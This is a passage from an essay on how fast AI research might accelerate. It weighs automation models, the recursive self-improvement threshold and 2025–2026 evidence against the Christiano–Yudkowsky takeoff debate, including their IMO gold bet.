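Going from 90% to 100% automation makes research ten times as fast if every task is indispensable, but only about a quarter faster under the geometric average. Going from 99% to 100% makes no difference in any column, because at 99% people are already putting 100 times the usual labour into the remaining tasks and so keeping up with the AI.

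This depends on how much labour AI supplies. Alexander quotes an example in which 100 million AIs work on software, compared with about 20,000 good human researchers today, a 5,000-fold increase in labour. With that increase instead of a 100-fold one, automating the last 1% of tasks makes research 50 times as fast if every task is indispensable, and about 12% faster on Davidson's best guess.

So Christiano is roughly right unless the remaining tasks are close to indispensable and AI labour is extremely plentiful. Even then, the speed-up is sudden only if the last tasks are automated quickly. Both versions assume, as Davidson's model does, that people can immediately move to the remaining work and divide it among themselves. But a hundred people can't sign off a single training run 100 times as fast as one person, and a chip designer may need years to become useful at something else. Where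 people can't move to the remaining tasks or divide them up, those tasks hold research back more, and automating them matters more.

*Weak point in most important century full automation*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, similarly argues that automating "almost everything" might have far less effect than automating everything. Explosive progress would therefore require that any tasks left to people be few and limited.

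Some bottlenecks would remain even if no humans were involved. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AGIs with no extra machinery would speed up hardware research about 100-fold but raise economic output only about sixfold. Software research would be limited by the computing power available for experiments.

### Later models

Davidson admitted that his treatment of investment was crude, because he assumed how spending would change at the wake-up. *GATE* (2025), by Epoch AI, the research group that had programmed his model, combines a model of AI development based on computing power with models of automation and economic growth. It calculates investment within the model instead of assuming it, and includes adjustment costs for rapid changes. This matters for Christiano's argument, which relies on investors anticipating the profits and paying for the intermediate systems.

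*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models what happens once AI can do all of AI research. The result depends on the initial speed-up in software progress, the returns to software research, the diminishing returns to adding parallel labour, and how far algorithms are from their limits. In a summary published by Forethought, Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. These years of progress are measured at recent rates, which reflect both better software and more computing power, but in the model software alone has to produce them. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in its exact numbers.

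That leaves open whether progress could start to feed on itself before AI does everything. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek took up this question in a 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, on when partial automation is enough for explosive growth. A stripped-down case shows what is at stake. Hold human labour and computing power fixed, and suppose that AI labour grows in line with algorithmic efficiency. Under the geometric average, a 1% gain in efficiency raises total research effort by *f*%, where *f* is again the automated share. If the returns to research are *r*, this leads in the long run to a further gain of *f* × *r* per cent. Progress keeps speeding up if

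*f* × *r* > 1

With Davidson's figure of 1.25 for *r*, AI would have to automate more than 80% of research tasks. If *r* were 2, the threshold would drop to half, and if *r* were below one, even full automation would not be enough.

The answer changes if tasks are harder to substitute for one another. With ρ at −0.5, unlimited AI labour on half the tasks can make research at most eight times as fast, and unlimited AI labour on 90% of them can make it at most 1,000 times as fast. Partial automation can still accelerate research enormously, but the acceleration can sustain itself only if AI keeps taking over new tasks.

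## What the evidence shows by late 2026

To use the condition *f* × *r* > 1, we need to know what share of AI research AI has automated, and nobody has a good figure for that. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, replaced the share with quantities that AI companies could measure. In their version, progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour or computing power if

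returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Like the returns to research in the simpler condition, each of these is the percentage gain in one thing from a 1% gain in another. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms. Multiplying the gains together gives the further improvement in algorithms that results from a 1% improvement. If it is more than 1%, AI research has crossed the threshold that Yudkowsky compared to a chain reaction.

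### What one more point is worth

Cunningham and colleagues took the returns to research to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seemed to be tripling every year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On past data, 1% more effective compute adds about 0.065 points to the index, so a whole point takes about 15%. One more point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15% to pay for the next:

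1 × 0.15 × 6.5 ≈ 1

Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. To meet the condition, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

They then estimated how much each point has raised productivity in practice. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 9% per point. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, staff would have needed to become nearly 12 times as productive.

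Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. At 9% a point, each improvement leads to another 0.56 times its size. If the figures stayed there, the series would add up to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56), so algorithms would eventually improve about 2.3 times as fast as they would without the feedback, given the same growth in staff and chips. They would then stay at that pace instead of accelerating further.

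Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put AI research further below the threshold. They also think a point is worth more than it used to be, which an average over 16 points could hide. For example, if the last four points had raised staff productivity from two to four times its old level, each would have been worth 17%.

The returns to research are just as uncertain. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms for pretraining, the main phase of training, cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year. A 2026 Epoch estimate, which covers the whole training process, puts the cut at a tenth of the previous year's requirement. If research inputs triple each year, the 2024 estimate gives returns of ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1, and the 2026 estimate gives ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1. With returns of 2.1, the threshold falls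 to about 7% a point, which is below the 9% estimate.

This doesn't show that AI has crossed the threshold. Research inputs may have grown much more than threefold recently, which would bring the returns back down. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding AI internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Other researchers put algorithmic progress at only 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. If better algorithms help mainly in bigger training runs, AI could keep inventing them and still make little progress until it had more chips.

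It is also unclear how far AI labour can replace computing power. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power went on experiments rather than final training runs, so a huge number of automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025, using data on leading AI companies and changes in the relative price of labour and chips. Labour and computing power came out as substitutes in one version of their model, but as complements in another that allowed for experiments growing along with the leading models, meaning that a shortage of one limits the value of the other. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive.

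AI may also improve some parts of training much more than others. If two necessary processes each use half the computing power and AI improves only one of them, total efficiency can at most double. Progress would then speed up briefly and then stall. But the calibration holds computing power fixed, whereas Christiano expected profits from AI to pay for more chips. Including that loop makes the threshold easier to reach.

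### How much of the research AI does

AI's share of Google's new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Human developers still review this code. Yet Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the company's new model, found that there had been no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development.

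Decrypt reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take a different view on 29 November, when he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had just released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. But as Faisal (2026) noted in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI that helps researchers design, train and debug its successors, and he did not claim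 that the loop runs on its own.

Both accounts could be true. If coding takes a third of researchers' time and AI makes it four times as fast, the work as a whole goes only a third faster. That would help the laboratory but be hard to detect in a trend that also depends on chips. The October finding is better evidence about research speed than release dates are, because Google compared its progress with a trend, whereas release dates are partly a business decision.

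Epoch AI tested a more demanding skill in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026. It asked AI models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. The test covered only one problem and required AI to do the inventing alone. An AI that fails at that could still save human researchers a lot of time.

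Surveys of staff give much higher figures for that kind of help. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain, and technical workers surveyed in early 2026 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The same calculation gives only 2–4% per point with METR's figures.

People are not very good at judging how much AI speeds up their own work. In a randomised METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, though they believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown is out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust self-reports. Anthropic found that its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This measure doesn't rely on self-reports, although more code doesn't necessarily mean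 more progress.

Anthropic also tested research judgement by comparing Claude with human researchers on decisions that come up in AI research. In April 2026, its Mythos Preview model did better than the humans 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Claude seems to be moving through the human range gradually, at least on this test.

Many AI researchers expect the rest to be gradual too. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. These were the people who accepted out of 182 invited, so they may not be typical. Seventeen described a path from coding help to AI that carries out research by itself, but they disagreed about what would happen after that. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release such models, half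 expected companies to keep them for internal use. If that happens, outsiders may see little of the build-up that Christiano hoped would serve as a warning.

### Forecasts that fit both views

Growth has stayed near its usual rate, as Yudkowsky expected. World output has not grown by 10% in any year since the 2021 conversations.

Christiano thought a year of 10% growth was very likely before any catastrophe, but he warned that it might come too late to be a useful test. In the comments on his post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he later suggested a 25% chance of four such years in a row before 2045. Ordinary growth in 2026 is unsurprising on both views.

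Coding assistants went from poor to useful over several years, as Christiano predicted. This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view, since he had said that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap would surprise him much. It still counts a little because, as Christiano argued, a person who says anything could happen should be a bit surprised each time the boring thing happens.

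In 2022, Christiano forecast how much AI would be worth elsewhere in the economy by the time it doubled the pace of AI research. That forecast remains untested. If Google's account is typical, the doubling has not happened yet. In one 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The forecast would fail if AI research doubled in speed while so few executives reported a difference.

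Cunningham and colleagues describe how that could happen. AI might become very good at narrow, easily checked work, such as making algorithms more efficient, but improve less at the messier work that most of the economy depends on. AI research would then speed up well before economic growth did. This would count against Christiano's economic forecasts, but not against his claim that research accelerates gradually.

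### Forecasts that separate them

Christiano was closer on investment. He expected AI spending to reach trillions of dollars a year, mostly in the hope of future profits, with revenues probably in the trillions too. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta made about $410 billion in capital investments in 2025, by Tom's Hardware's count, and the plans for 2026 that Fortune reported in October total as much as $740 billion. This is short of trillions, and not all of it is for AI. But Christiano said a jump from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year would move him towards Yudkowsky's view, and spending has grown greatly without such a jump.

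The spending counts against Yudkowsky's view that the economy is too sluggish to reward AI, but much less against his argument about prototypes, since he allowed that a trillion dollars might go into the wrong part of the field.

Later in 2021, Yudkowsky thought he had found a small example of such a prototype. EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games, needed perhaps a quarter as much practice as the best comparable version of DeepMind's MuZero. Christiano answered that few people had worked on that problem and that earlier programs had made similar gains. He said he would be really surprised if the paper turned out to be crucial to making robots work. He expected anything close to transformative AI to come from a field with far more work behind it than language models had in 2021.

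So far he has been right about this. The leading systems of 2026 were developed from those language models by some of the best-funded companies in the world. Yudkowsky's prototype could still appear, since he expected it only shortly before the end, but mainstream systems have advanced further than he had reason to expect. He did say in 2021 that he would be only mildly surprised if AI were a big deal in ten years without being a "crazy AGI".

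Revenue from coding tools is a better result for Yudkowsky. He had said that if he had to bet on a big jump in revenue, he would choose a lightly regulated product like Codex. Christiano suggested that Codex might start at less than $10 million a year and then double annually, which gives at most $160 million by 2025. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that Claude Code's annualized revenue had reached $1 billion, six months after its general release. Across the leading AI companies, revenue has grown more evenly, roughly tripling each year.

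Christiano also predicted that Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, would lose its large markup as competitors caught up. He set no firm date, but the markup has grown. Nvidia reported a gross margin of about 65% in the year to January 2022 and 75% in the year to January 2025, so its customers went from paying about 2.9 times the cost of production to paying four times. Yudkowsky had called the original markup "pretty un-Paul-ish". Nvidia's years-long lead in such a valuable market is some evidence against the idea that heavy investment keeps competitors close together.

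### The Olympiad bet

The two men looked for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano did not, but found none that would be settled before the end of the world. They did disagree about how likely it was that an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before the contest and meet the time limits and other conditions of the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed test for AI. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance at 8% and recorded Yudkowsky's figure as at least 16%. Christiano put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem, which he defined as problem 6 in most years, at 4%.

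The stakes were credit for forecasting, measured in bits, rather than money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get one bit because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had (log₂ 2 = 1). If none did, Christiano would get about an eighth of a bit because he had thought that outcome only slightly more likely than Yudkowsky had, at 92% versus 84% (log₂ (92 ÷ 84) ≈ 0.13).

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level on that year's problems. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* records that the model worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Some people were unsure whether the bet's deadline was the contest or the end of the year. Christiano said he had meant an AI built before the contest, in a comment on the page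 of a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The market eventually resolved to yes, with his confirmation.

So Yudkowsky won his bit. However, the AI systems did not solve problem 6, the hardest, which fits Christiano's forecast of only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the medal was an incremental step. The other problems were easy to medium by the contest's standards, and AI could already solve problems like these, so the advance was mainly in reliability. An AI had also reached silver-medal standard the year before.

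Christiano had said in advance that an AI gold might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, though he would raise it less if the hardest problems remained unsolved. He thought a win would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit progress more than the steady growth of models does. But he also thought the bet was weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving. He badly underestimated how soon AI would win gold, although it did reach silver first.
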